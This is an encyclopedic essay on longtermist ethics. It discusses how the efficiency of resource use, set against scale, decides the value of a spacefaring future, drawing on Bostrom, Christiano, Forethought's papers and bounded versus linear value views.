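# Efficiency of resource use and the value of the long-term future

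## Resources, efficiency and the claim that efficiency decides

In the ethics of the long-term future, the efficiency of resource use is the value a civilisation gets from each unit of matter and energy, compared with the most it could have got. A civilisation that spread through space would have enormous resources and could use them in very different ways. Two civilisations might settle the same billions of galaxies, one filling them with flourishing lives and the other with machinery that feels nothing. Most people would say the second had wasted nearly everything it had. Several writers hold that even a populous, rich and fairly happy civilisation could waste nearly everything, if another use of the same resources would have been thousands or millions of times better, and that nobody should expect the best uses to come about by luck.

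Part of this claim is arithmetic, which is hard to dispute if one accepts the assumptions. The rest is about ethics and how future people are likely to behave, much of which is debatable.

### What there is to use

*Reachable resources* are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to and use. They are finite because the universe is expanding and more distant galaxies recede faster, so a ship leaving now could catch only those within some billions of light years. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that there are 20 billion such galaxies. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, uses a figure of roughly 10²² star systems, or about 500 billion per galaxy. Forethought, a research organisation, published both pieces. On these figures, the Milky Way is one part in 20 billion of the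 reachable resources, and the solar system is one part in 10²².

### Measuring the value of a future

Saying that one future is a tenth as good as another requires a unit of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill take theirs from decision theory and measure value by gambles. They assign value 0 to extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor takes its place, and value 1 to a *best feasible future*. The value of any other future, F, is the probability p at which getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. A note in MacAskill (2025), which is part of the same series as *No Easy Eutopia*, *Better Futures*, gives this definition as v(F) = p exactly when F ∼ (p·B, (1 − p)·E), where B is a best feasible future, E is extinction and ∼ means "equally good".

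The claim about waste is stranger than it first sounds, because valuing a future at less than 0.5 means thinking that a guarantee of it would be worse than a coin toss between extinction and a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitive for futures that seem wonderful, but they accept it for many of them.

The scale exists for any moral view that ranks such gambles completely and consistently. The formal conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. If some futures are incomparable, as some reasonable views imply, their values cannot all be expressed as fractions on one scale. Using the scale does not commit anyone to gambling, because one can think a gamble better than a certainty and still hold that staking everyone's life on it would be wrong.

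A best feasible future is one at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution. It would fall short of the physical optimum if fewer than one future in ten thousand came close to that optimum. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *near-best* if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, *mostly-great* if it has at least 50%, and *near-zero* if it has less than 1%, though the 1% figure is only a working threshold. None of these thresholds has moral significance of its own, so a rise from 10% to 20% of the value of a best feasible future is worth exactly as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

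Values on this scale are relative. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to see that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had supposed. On the view that value grows in proportion to resources, that discovery cut the measured value of every Earth-bound future by the same factor, although nothing about life in those futures had changed.

### Share used times efficiency

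The arithmetic is simplest on a *linear view*, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. Linear views are separable at large scales, meaning that one can value each region of space and time by itself and add up the results, so the thousandth happy galaxy adds as much value as the first. A view that values variety, so that further copies of the same life add less and less, is not linear.

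Suppose a civilisation puts a share sᵢ of reachable resources to a use with efficiency eᵢ, where *efficiency of use* is the value per unit as a fraction of what the best feasible use would yield. That parcel contributes sᵢ × eᵢ. Adding the parcels gives

V = s × e,

where s is the total share of reachable resources in use and e is the average efficiency, weighted by resources. Neither factor can exceed 1. Efficiency can fall below 0, because resources can go into producing suffering.

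The formula makes two simplifications. It treats the best feasible future as one that uses practically all resources at full efficiency. It also leaves out any gains from trade and specialisation that would make a billion galaxies more productive per galaxy than a thousand. MacAskill's series also assumes roughly constant returns at large scales.

The table applies the formula to three imagined futures. The last column gives the number of galaxies that would produce the same value if used at full efficiency.

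| Future | Share used | Average efficiency | Value | Equivalent in galaxies at full efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast and wasteful | 90% | one millionth | 0.0000009 | 18,000 |
| Small and excellent | 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 200 million |
| Vast and fairly good | 90% | 60% | 0.54 | 10.8 billion |

The wasteful civilisation has ninety times the resources of the small one but achieves about one 11,000th as much value. Its future is as good as a gamble with nine chances in ten million of a best feasible future, and extinction otherwise. The fairly good civilisation is mostly-great but well short of near-best. More territory would not make it near-best, because at 60% efficiency even using every star yields only 0.6. Since neither the share of resources nor the efficiency can exceed 1, their product cannot exceed the smaller of the two. A near-best future therefore needs both to be at least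 90%, and a mostly-great one needs both to be at least 50%.

A future with a tiny value on this scale need not be bleak. One worth as much as eighteen thousand galaxies put to their best possible use would contain an immense amount of good. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren or hollow, since our own world with all its harm and pain removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

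On a linear view, the definitions imply that a low-efficiency future cannot be near-best. They leave three substantive questions open.

One question is whether value is linear in resources. If total value has a ceiling, mediocre use of enough resources might come close to it.

The claim that efficiency decides also depends on how widely efficiency varies among the uses that future people are likely to choose. The figure of one millionth in the table is illustrative, not measured. If ordinary good lives already reached 60% of the best feasible efficiency, the vast and wasteful future would have little practical relevance.

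The remaining question is whether high efficiency could arise without anyone seeking it. *Optimising for the good* means choosing a use of resources because it is good, and being ready to change it if something else proved better. *Incidental value* arises as a by-product of pursuing something else. People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the essay that follows *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. So even if only one use of resources in a billion were highly efficient, pessimism would follow only if few people would look for that use, or if those who looked would get it wrong.

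### How the idea developed

The early literature concentrated on the share. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observed that advanced technology could sustain a very large population of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay in settling it prevents a great many lives worth living. He nevertheless advised utilitarians to favour safety over speed, because the probability that settlement happens at all matters far more than its date. He largely assumed that the settlers would be happy.

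Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* considers how much pleasure or pain a unit of energy can produce. According to the *Hedonium* entry in the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's online reference work, the essay introduced the word *hedonium* for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure, and *dolorium* for matter arranged to produce the most pain. For someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, hedonium would be the best possible use of a given amount of resources and dolorium the worst.

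A year later, in the 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom named the failure that combines a large share with a low yield. The article classifies the ways humanity could permanently lose its potential, of which extinction is only one. In an *unconsummated realisation*, humanity develops mature technology, with nearly the greatest control over nature that is feasible, but uses it so poorly that it realises only a small fraction of the value it could have had. Bostrom gives no number for this fraction. One of his examples is a wealthy civilisation of machines without consciousness. In other, far less sinister examples, there might be much less conscious experience than the resources could have supported, a vast number of minds far less happy than they could have been, or very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of value.

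In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano, a researcher later known for his work on AI alignment, linked efficiency to intention by comparing two reasons for optimism. People bargaining in their own interest might create a world that is good to live in, or some people might deliberately use their influence to make the world good. Christiano judged that deliberate effort would account for most of the value, even if altruists held only a small part of the resources.

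Forethought's work in 2025 and 2026 combined these ideas and set thresholds for them. *No Easy Eutopia* concludes that, on linear views, a mostly-great future must use most of the reachable resources, and use them for something very specific. In that paper, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought the distribution of efficiency was probably *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme cases hold much of the total. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines efficiency as moral value per unit of resource and is more cautious. In it, MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic on whether the most efficient uses are a thousand times as efficient as nearly all other likely ones. The two papers share an author and appeared five months apart, which suggests that the question is still unsettled.

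### Two thresholds

Escaping near-zero value takes far less efficiency than reaching a near-best future. A civilisation that uses 90% of reachable resources gets out of the near-zero band at an average efficiency of about 1.1%, but needs 100% to be near-best.

If most of the likely uses of resources achieve less than 90% of the value of the best use, near-best futures are hard to get, but most futures could still be worth 20% or 40% as much as the best. To show that most futures are worth almost nothing, one has to show that typical uses are worse than the best by a factor of a hundred or more.

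Much of the practical case for caring about efficiency needs only the modest result. MacAskill thinks we have a more than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if we do, the future will have less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If we use 80% and 10% as round figures, removing all risk of catastrophe gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while making the surviving future as good as possible gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk altogether. This calculation uses a value of 10%, which is ten times too high to count as near-zero. MacAskill treats the feasibility of either task as a separate question, and as the strongest objection to giving priority to the quality of the future.

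The gap between the thresholds would matter little if no futures fell within it. Bostrom once suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the optimal track. Forethought's 2026 paper interprets this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. Altruists could then follow Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and lose nothing by ignoring futures of intermediate value.

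MacAskill and Assadi doubt that there is such a pull, and give a case in which the rule goes wrong. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to nothing, but would also make the future permanently 5% less valuable. The rule favours the government, even though it would lower expected value from 99% to 95% of the value of a future with neither extinction nor the government.

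What counts as a "catastrophe" also depends on the threshold chosen. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the same paper, applies the term "existential catastrophe" to anything that keeps the future below 10% of what it would otherwise have been. A future at 5% is a catastrophe by that standard, even though it is five times the near-zero threshold.

### Why efficiency and not scale

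In the formula, halving either resources or efficiency halves the value. Efficiency is called decisive because the two are likely to behave very differently.

Almost any ambitious goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources. Christiano imagines one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. The altruist would be foolish to start making people happy at home while the rival expanded unchecked. Both do better to acquire resources first, or agree on how to divide them, and use them later for what they care about. Competition among such agents favours patient agents, but does not tend to favour selfish goals over generous ones.

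If that is right, ambitious civilisations with quite different values will end up using similar shares of resources. Those shares might range from 10% to 100%, a tenfold difference, while efficiency, the value produced per unit of resources, depends on a civilisation's values and may vary a millionfold. Efficiency can also be negative, in which case the expansion that would multiply the value of a good civilisation makes the future worse. At an efficiency of −10%, going from using 1% of reachable resources to 90% changes the value of the future from −0.001 to −0.09, which is ninety times worse.

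The argument assumes that agents can make long-term plans and act on them. Christiano grants that animals do not reason this way and that human organisations have mostly been bad at it, but he expects this to change once people can build institutions or machines that keep pursuing a long-term goal. The argument also assumes that someone will try to settle space, which Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reason to doubt. They think widespread settlement is likely if humanity survives, but they note that a bigger society need not make existing people better off, so most people may never want one. A few determined settlers would be enough to prove Christiano right, unless everyone else could stop them from leaving.

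If a civilisation stays at home, its value depends mostly on its scale and hardly at all on its efficiency. An ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, if the other galaxies were not put to especially good use. The vast and wasteful civilisation in the table, at a millionth of the best efficiency, would still be worth 18,000 times as much as that Milky Way society. On a linear view, a society that never left the solar system would achieve about one part in 10²² of the possible value, even if it were free, happy and without any fault that its members would recognise.

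## Common-sense utopia, and whether scale can make up for low efficiency

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such a society, which they call *common-sense utopia*. It fits around one star. A hundred billion people are alive in it at any time, on Earth or beyond as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

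Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they wish, and does not much mind what they choose, will probably call this at least a mostly-great future, while on a linear view it is worth almost nothing. The disagreement matters for efficiency because if one star's worth of good lives achieves a large part of all possible value, a civilisation with 10²² star systems could waste nearly all its resources and still come close to the best possible future.

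### What one utopia is worth

On a linear view, common-sense utopia achieves at most one part in 10²² of the possible value, even if its people make the best possible use of their star. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On the linear view, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable. This valuation seems intuitively wrong to MacAskill, whether or not anyone would act on it.

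*Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) reports a stronger intuition. Its authors can think of no future so good that it would be worth giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Probably few people would disagree. Because gambles define the scale of value, refusing this one implies that the utopia is worth more than 0.001 on that scale, which is at least 10¹⁹ times its value on a linear view.

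Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a utopia worth 0.005 would pass and still count as near-zero. To show that the utopia is mostly-great, one would have to prefer it to a coin toss between extinction and a best feasible future. To show that it is near-best, one would have to prefer it to the same gamble with a 90% chance of the best future. The intuition presumably weakens as the odds improve.

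There are reasons to distrust it even at long odds. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so part of the resistance may come from what we owe those people rather than from the value of the possible futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect a bias like the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to good fortune and want more. People imagine that a society just within reach would be nearly ideal, but after living in it for a while they might see how much better it could be.

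Decision theory gives a more principled reason to cap value. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so the expected winnings are infinite and any finite entry fee looks worth paying. If value has a ceiling, the later prizes add less and less, and a huge gain no longer justifies a large sacrifice when its probability is low enough.

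### How waste can be near-best

Bounded total utilitarianism is the simplest example of a view with a ceiling. It adds up everyone's wellbeing, as total utilitarianism does, and then applies a function that always rises but never passes some limit. One such function is

v = x / (x + 1),

where x is the amount of good a linear view would count, in units of one common-sense utopia. One utopia scores 0.5, nine score 0.9 and 99 score 0.99. The table assumes that each utopia uses its star at full efficiency.

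| Future | x | Value on a linear view | Value with a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 1 | 10⁻²² | 0.5 |
| 1,000 star systems at 1% efficiency | 10 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.91 |
| 90% of star systems at one-millionth efficiency | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0000009 | almost 1 |
| All star systems at one-thousandth efficiency | 10¹⁹ | 0.001 | almost 1 |
| All star systems at full efficiency | 10²² | 1 | 1 |

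A civilisation that uses every star system at a thousandth of the best efficiency has near-zero value on a linear view. With the low ceiling, its value falls short of the maximum by one part in 10¹⁹. If the best use of a star were far better than common-sense utopia, this civilisation would contain the value of even more such utopias and come even closer to the ceiling.

Scale can also compensate for low efficiency if value has a low ceiling, because nine excellent star systems are then enough for a near-best future, even if everything else is lifeless rock. People who hold this view could give up nearly all territory to people who think value grows linearly with resources, and lose almost nothing they value. This makes trade between the two groups attractive.

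Whether scale can make up for low efficiency depends on how low the ceiling on value is. In the more general formula v = x / (x + k), k is the number of utopias needed to get halfway to the ceiling. For a civilisation that uses the whole reachable universe at one-thousandth efficiency to be near-best, k must be below about 10¹⁸. According to Forethought's paper, the ceiling has to lie in a fairly small range, low enough that most futures would get close to it and high enough that the present world is not already close to it. The size of this range depends on how far civilisations spread. If most settle the reachable universe, k can be anything up to 10¹⁸ or so. If most stay around one star, k has to be less than a ninth of a utopia, which leaves much less room above the present world.

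### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

The formula so far leaves out alien civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view puts the ceiling on the value of the whole universe, including any such civilisations. They argue that humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. If so, a bounded view is linear in practice, and scale does not make up for low efficiency.

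Whether this works depends on the shape of the curve. Let B be the value that exists elsewhere whatever we do, and X the most that humanity could add, both in utopias. With the function x / (x + k), humanity's contribution as a fraction of the best it could make is

v = (x / X) × (B + k + X) / (B + k + x).

The first factor is the linear value. The second factor is at most 1 + X / (B + k), so if B is 99 times X, it changes the result by about 1% at most. The civilisation with one-thousandth efficiency is then worth about 0.00101, not almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill are therefore right for this curve, however low k is.

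The function 1 − exp(−x/k) also rises towards a ceiling, but here the background cancels out:

v = (1 − exp(−x/k)) / (1 − exp(−X/k)).

With k equal to one utopia, the wasteful civilisation is again worth almost 1, no matter how many aliens there are. This is because the slope of this curve falls by the same factor over every stretch of length k, wherever that stretch begins, whereas the slope of x / (x + k) changes more and more slowly as x grows. The result depends on whether humanity's contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and it is not enough for the contribution to be small compared with the background.

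The function tanh behaves the same way. Far from zero, tanh(T/k) is close to 1 − 2exp(−2T/k), so it has the exponential shape with half the k. Forethought's paper gives tanh as its example of a bounded function and argues that bounded views are nearly linear against a large background. For tanh, this holds only if everything humanity could add is small compared with k.

A drawback of the exponential shape is that a large background multiplies every contribution humanity could make by exp(−B/k), which may be extremely small. This factor cancels out on a scale from extinction at 0 to a best feasible future at 1. But if the background is large, one would still have to believe that distant aliens had already produced practically all the value there could be.

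### Which backgrounds are large enough

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give more careful conditions for a similar result. They study *variable value views*, which multiply a population's average welfare by a function of its size that levels off at a ceiling. They prove that as the background population grows, these views come to agree with *critical-level utilitarianism*, which counts each life by how far its welfare lies above or below a critical level. Here the critical level is the average welfare of the background population. The same is true of average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare alone: it also comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism as the background grows.

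In their definition, how large the background population has to be can depend on the options being compared. They can give no general threshold for variable value views, because the function of population size may stay nearly linear up to any population size. They do have a formula for average utilitarianism. Suppose the background population has an average welfare of zero, and compare adding ten billion people at welfare 2 with adding a vastly larger number at welfare 1. Critical-level utilitarianism favours the larger group. By their formula, average utilitarianism does too once the background population exceeds about ten billion.

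Tarsney and Thomas use "ordinal convergence" for agreement about which option is better. Cardinal convergence also requires agreement about how much better it is, which takes a far larger background population. With Z people in the background, adding n people at welfare 1 raises the average to n / (n + Z). This is the curve x / (x + k) with k = Z, and it is nearly straight only while n is much smaller than Z.

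Efficiency depends on cardinal values, meaning how much better one outcome is than another, because the values are defined by gambles. The exponential version of bounded total utilitarianism ranks outcomes that involve no risk exactly as total utilitarianism does, with or without a background, since more total wellbeing is always better. Yet it never converges to total utilitarianism cardinally, because the background cancels out of every comparison. The theorem on variable value views does not extend to it.

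Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the background population includes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals that have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. If all vertebrates count, there have been at least 5 × 10²⁰ over 500 million years. These numbers are enormous compared with the ten billion or so humans alive in the near future, but tiny compared with the 10⁵² lives that Bostrom thought a spacefaring civilisation might support. The background population could outweigh a future on that scale only if it also included aliens.

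Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is at least about 150 times the size of the part we could reach, so if civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99% of them should be out of our reach. They nevertheless call the existence of such civilisations entirely speculative, while Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely if the universe is as large as leading theories imply. This disagreement matters a great deal because, if we are alone, X is far larger than B, and x / (x + k) with a low k is then far from linear.

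Even a crowded universe might not be enough for a bounded total utilitarian, because B measures total value, not the number of minds. If the pleasures and pains of a vast background roughly cancel, B is close to zero. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that small, short-lived animals make up most of the background, with an average welfare near zero and perhaps slightly below. The other hypothesis they take seriously is that members of advanced alien civilisations make up most of it, and their average welfare could be very high, very low or anything in between. If it were very high, variable value views would converge on a high critical level. On those views, filling the reachable universe with mildly happy people would then make things worse, and the efficiency of such a civilisation would be negative.

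### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Tarsney and Thomas discuss the obvious way to stop distant aliens from mattering, which is for people to evaluate only the part of the universe they could still affect. They object that this rule gives up the simple aim of making the world better. It can also set people with identical values against each other.

In their example, two average utilitarians, A and B, follow the rule. A acts first and must create either one person with welfare 0, who will be gone before B acts, or one person with welfare −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If A creates the person at 0, B has no one else to include in the average and creates the one person at 6, so the average from A's standpoint is 3. If A creates the person at −1, B creates the three people at 5 because they raise the average more, and it comes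 to 3.5. A therefore creates the person at −1, although both A and B would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a related idea, a ceiling on the *difference* that humanity makes to the universe. Their main objection is that such views violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. It is hard to see why someone who cares only about how good the world is would prefer the dominated option.

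Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, use a coin toss to show the problem. The numbers measure how good the whole world is, and x is any positive amount.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Suppose the outcomes depend on a fair coin flip. Doing nothing yields 10 on heads and 0 on tails, option A yields 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and option B yields 10 on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is positive. B stochastically dominates A, since both offer a 50% chance of 10 and B's other outcome is better. But compared with doing nothing, A makes a difference of 10 either way, while B makes a difference of 0 on heads and 20 + x on tails. Anyone who dislikes risk in the difference they make will choose A if x is small enough. If the value they place on a difference has a low upper bound,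 they may choose A however large x is. For example, if a difference of d has the value d / (d + 10), A is worth 0.5 and B is worth less than 0.5 for any x.

Greaves and colleagues also show that several people who reason like this can defeat their shared purpose. The same could happen to civilisations. Suppose a million civilisations each choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of a thousand such utopias, with extinction otherwise. With the ceiling used in the table, each civilisation values the guarantee at 0.5 and the gamble at about 0.01, so they all choose the guarantee and the universe contains a million utopias. If they had all gambled independently, it would almost certainly have contained about ten million.

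It may be possible to repair the view. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes, among other changes, sorting the possible outcomes before comparing them. On one reading, this means subtracting the worst outcome of doing nothing from the worst outcome of acting, and so on up to the best. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. The differences are then 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + x for B, so B ranks higher, as it should.

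However, anyone who adopts this repair may have to accept the gamble that the ceiling was meant to rule out. Suppose that our uncertainty about the rest of the universe is spread smoothly over a range much wider than anything humanity could add. A 0.1% chance of adding 10²² utopias then shifts every point of the sorted distribution up by about 10¹⁹ utopias. After sorting, the gamble looks like a sure gain of that size, which is far better than one guaranteed utopia.

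### Goods and bads

Real civilisations will probably contain some suffering, so a bounded view needs a way to combine bads with goods. One way is to apply the ceiling to the total of goods and a corresponding floor to the total of bads, then add the results. The other is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the ceiling to the difference.

The two methods can rank a simple pair of futures differently. Suppose a mixed future has ten utopias' worth of goods and one of bads, while a pure future has five utopias' worth of goods and no bads. Joint counting gives the mixed future 9/10, or 0.9, and the pure one 5/6, or about 0.83. Separate counting gives the mixed future 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and leaves the pure one at about 0.83.

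Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count goods and bads separately, but in a large civilisation this lets a tiny proportion of bads greatly reduce the total value. Suppose that people settle all 10²² star systems and one part in 10²² of what they produce is bad. The goods score almost 1, the maximum. The bads amount to one star system's worth and score −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5 and the future is not even mostly-great. The same proportion of today's global wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

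When goods and bads are counted separately, scale can make matters worse. A civilisation in which bads always make up 1% of the total is worth about 0.49 around one star, about 0.09 across a thousand stars, and practically nothing across the reachable universe, where both totals have reached their limits and cancel out. Scale can therefore make up for inefficiency only if the inefficient uses are entirely harmless, as in a universe that is almost all empty rock with a few happy planets.

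Under joint counting, a future can contain far more that is bad and still be highly valuable. Even if 40% of a universal civilisation's output were bad and 60% good, the balance would be 2 × 10²¹ utopias and the value almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to what they call scale tipping. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly offset by happiness, the future would have the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly-great, and adding eight more would make it near-best. They say such a tiny change in the balance should not matter so much.

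This objection is weaker than it looks. A total utilitarian already accepts that a balanced universe is no better or worse than an empty one, and anyone who shares the bounded intuition thinks that adding a utopia to an empty universe makes an enormous difference. Scale tipping follows from these two views together. It should trouble people who deny that happiness elsewhere can cancel suffering, but they already had a reason to reject joint counting.

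### The missing floor

Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful floor on bads is implausible. Under separate counting, a world that already contains a million star systems of bads is within a millionth of the floor. Any further suffering, however much, would subtract less than a millionth, and a hundred-thousandth of a utopia would more than make up for it. Under joint counting, someone in a terrible world near the floor could rationally take a gamble with even odds of making it vastly worse or bringing it up to neutral.

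Forethought's paper imagines a solar system full of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can leave it alone, or use a technology that may end it painlessly before the suffering begins but will otherwise make it ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, using the technology is right only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. The paper considers it plausible that badness grows in this way, but says that making a wonderful society ten times as large does not seem close to ten times as good.

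But if there is a low ceiling on how good the future can be and no floor on how bad, survival looks dangerous. If the best possible future is only about as good as one or two utopias, and the worst is as bad as 10²² star systems of torment, then a chance of about one in 10²² of the worst outcome is enough to outweigh everything good. Few people could be confident that the chance is lower. So on this view extinction would probably be better than survival, unless, as MacAskill notes, aliens would settle our part of the universe if we died out and be even more likely to fill it with suffering. If a floor limits the worst future to being 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, its chance has to reach one in 10,000 to outweigh the good. On a linear view that treats goods and bads alike, the chance of the worst future has to be about as high as the chance of the best.

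### What a defender can say

A defender of bounded views can still count goods and bads jointly, put the ceiling on the value of the whole universe, and use the exponential curve. This view respects stochastic dominance, because more value in the universe is always better, and it does not become linear against a large background. It also avoids the problem, raised by Forethought, that on bounded views the fate of ancient societies and distant aliens affects what we should do today. As long as what happens elsewhere does not depend on what happens here, the background cancels out of every comparison, including comparisons of gambles. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion, and among smooth rising curves, only straight lines and exponentials have it.

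The problem of bads remains, and the exponential curve makes it much worse. If k is one utopia, a future whose bads exceed its goods by ten star systems' worth has a value of 1 − e¹⁰, or about −22,000. A one in 22,000 chance of such a future would cancel the value of a best feasible future. With a hundred star systems' worth of net bads, a chance of about one in 10⁴³ would be enough. Choosing a larger k helps with small amounts of suffering, but then one common-sense utopia is no longer worth much, and a vast net-bad future is still overwhelmingly bad. Someone could accept all this if they were practically certain that advanced civilisations would never produce more bad than good.

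Perhaps the best reply, though, is to avoid defending any single formula. People can understand the gamble against common-sense utopia, and nearly everyone gives the same answer. The cases against bounded views involve millions of galaxies of perfectly balanced joy and pain, or coin tosses correlated with the fate of other civilisations, and intuitions about those are hardly reliable. Each case shows that one formulation of the view is wrong, but none shows that a 0.1% chance of something better is worth more than the utopia.

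This reply is a strong argument against linear views, but it does less to show that low efficiency is harmless. The gamble only establishes a value above 0.001, and scale makes up for waste only given a particular low ceiling and a particular treatment of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a low ceiling on humanity's contribution, with joint counting, would probably make mostly-great futures easy to reach. They consider this a narrow and not very plausible slice of the possible views, but do not claim to have refuted it.

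### Uncertainty between the two views

Someone who is unsure which view is right has to combine them, and there is no agreed way to do so. The simplest method is to assume that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on every view, then average the values, weighting each view by how likely it is to be true. With equal credence in a linear view and one with a low ceiling, the civilisation that uses every star at one-thousandth efficiency is worth 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1, or just over 0.5, which makes it mostly-great rather than near-zero, as it would be on the linear view alone.

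Alternatively, one can assume that the views agree about the value of something small, such as the first common-sense utopia. The ceiling in the table is then worth two utopias, while the best feasible future on the linear view is worth 10²². With even credence, the wasteful civilisation is worth 0.001, the same as on the linear view alone. It would rise above the near-zero band only if credence in the linear view were below about two in 10²⁰.

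Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method based on extinction and the best feasible future because it depends on the size of the universe. Under this method, the cosmological discoveries of the 1920s should have cut the weight of linear views by a factor of over a billion. It seems absurd to give such views less weight because more is at stake, since they are the views on which scale matters.

They prefer methods that equalise how widely value varies across possible outcomes on each view, or that compare views in pairs. The pairwise method first compares a linear view with one that has a ceiling but no floor, since the two agree completely about bads. It then compares that second view with one that has both a ceiling and a floor, since those two agree about goods. On either approach, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view. If that is right, uncertainty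 about which view is correct gives us little reason to worry less about waste. However, letting a view with a credence of one in a billion billion decide the matter is the kind of fanaticism that made bounded views attractive in the first place. Forethought's 2026 paper makes a similar objection to methods that give great weight to views with extreme upsides, and notes that it is unclear whether such comparisons are even meaningful.

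The method used to compare value across moral views can reverse practical decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and 5% each of a near-best future and extinction, with an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. They divide their credence equally among a linear view, a view with a ceiling and a floor, and a view with a ceiling but no real floor. Setting the gap between extinction and the best future equal across all three views makes the cautious option much better, and the ambitious one far worse than extinction. Equalising the spread of value instead leaves the cautious option only slightly ahead. Comparing the views in pairs puts the ambitious option well ahead.

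## A universe of human beings, and how many lives the same energy could support

Common-sense utopia takes up one star, so on a linear view the obvious way to improve it is to repeat it. Suppose people settle all 10²² reachable star systems and live good lives around every one. Whether this future is near-best or near-zero depends on how many equally good lives the same matter and energy could have supported in some other form. Most writers have in mind *digital minds*, which run on computers. Lives may also differ in how good they are, but this section sets those differences aside.

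### Bostrom's comparison

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that an average star might sustain 10¹⁰ biological people. He estimates that the same star could power 10⁴² operations a second with a planet-sized computer. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computer could run 10²⁵ simulated minds, or 10¹⁵ for every biological person. If that ratio is right, a universe of human beings has at most a thousand-trillionth of the value it could have had.

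Most of the paper's other arithmetic is correct. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain 10¹³ stars. That makes 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time, or 10³⁸ lives a century if each lasts a hundred years. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives. Bostrom rounds this up to 10²⁹ and later writes "more than" 10²⁹, which is at least three times too high. The biological loss is about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, which fits Bostrom's "over ten trillion". Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, counts twenty times as many stars in the same supercluster, but this does not change the ratio of simulated to biological lives, because the number of stars cancels out. Tarsney also assumes only 300 million biological people per star, since most stars are red dwarfs and many lack Earth-like planets.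 That raises the ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁶.

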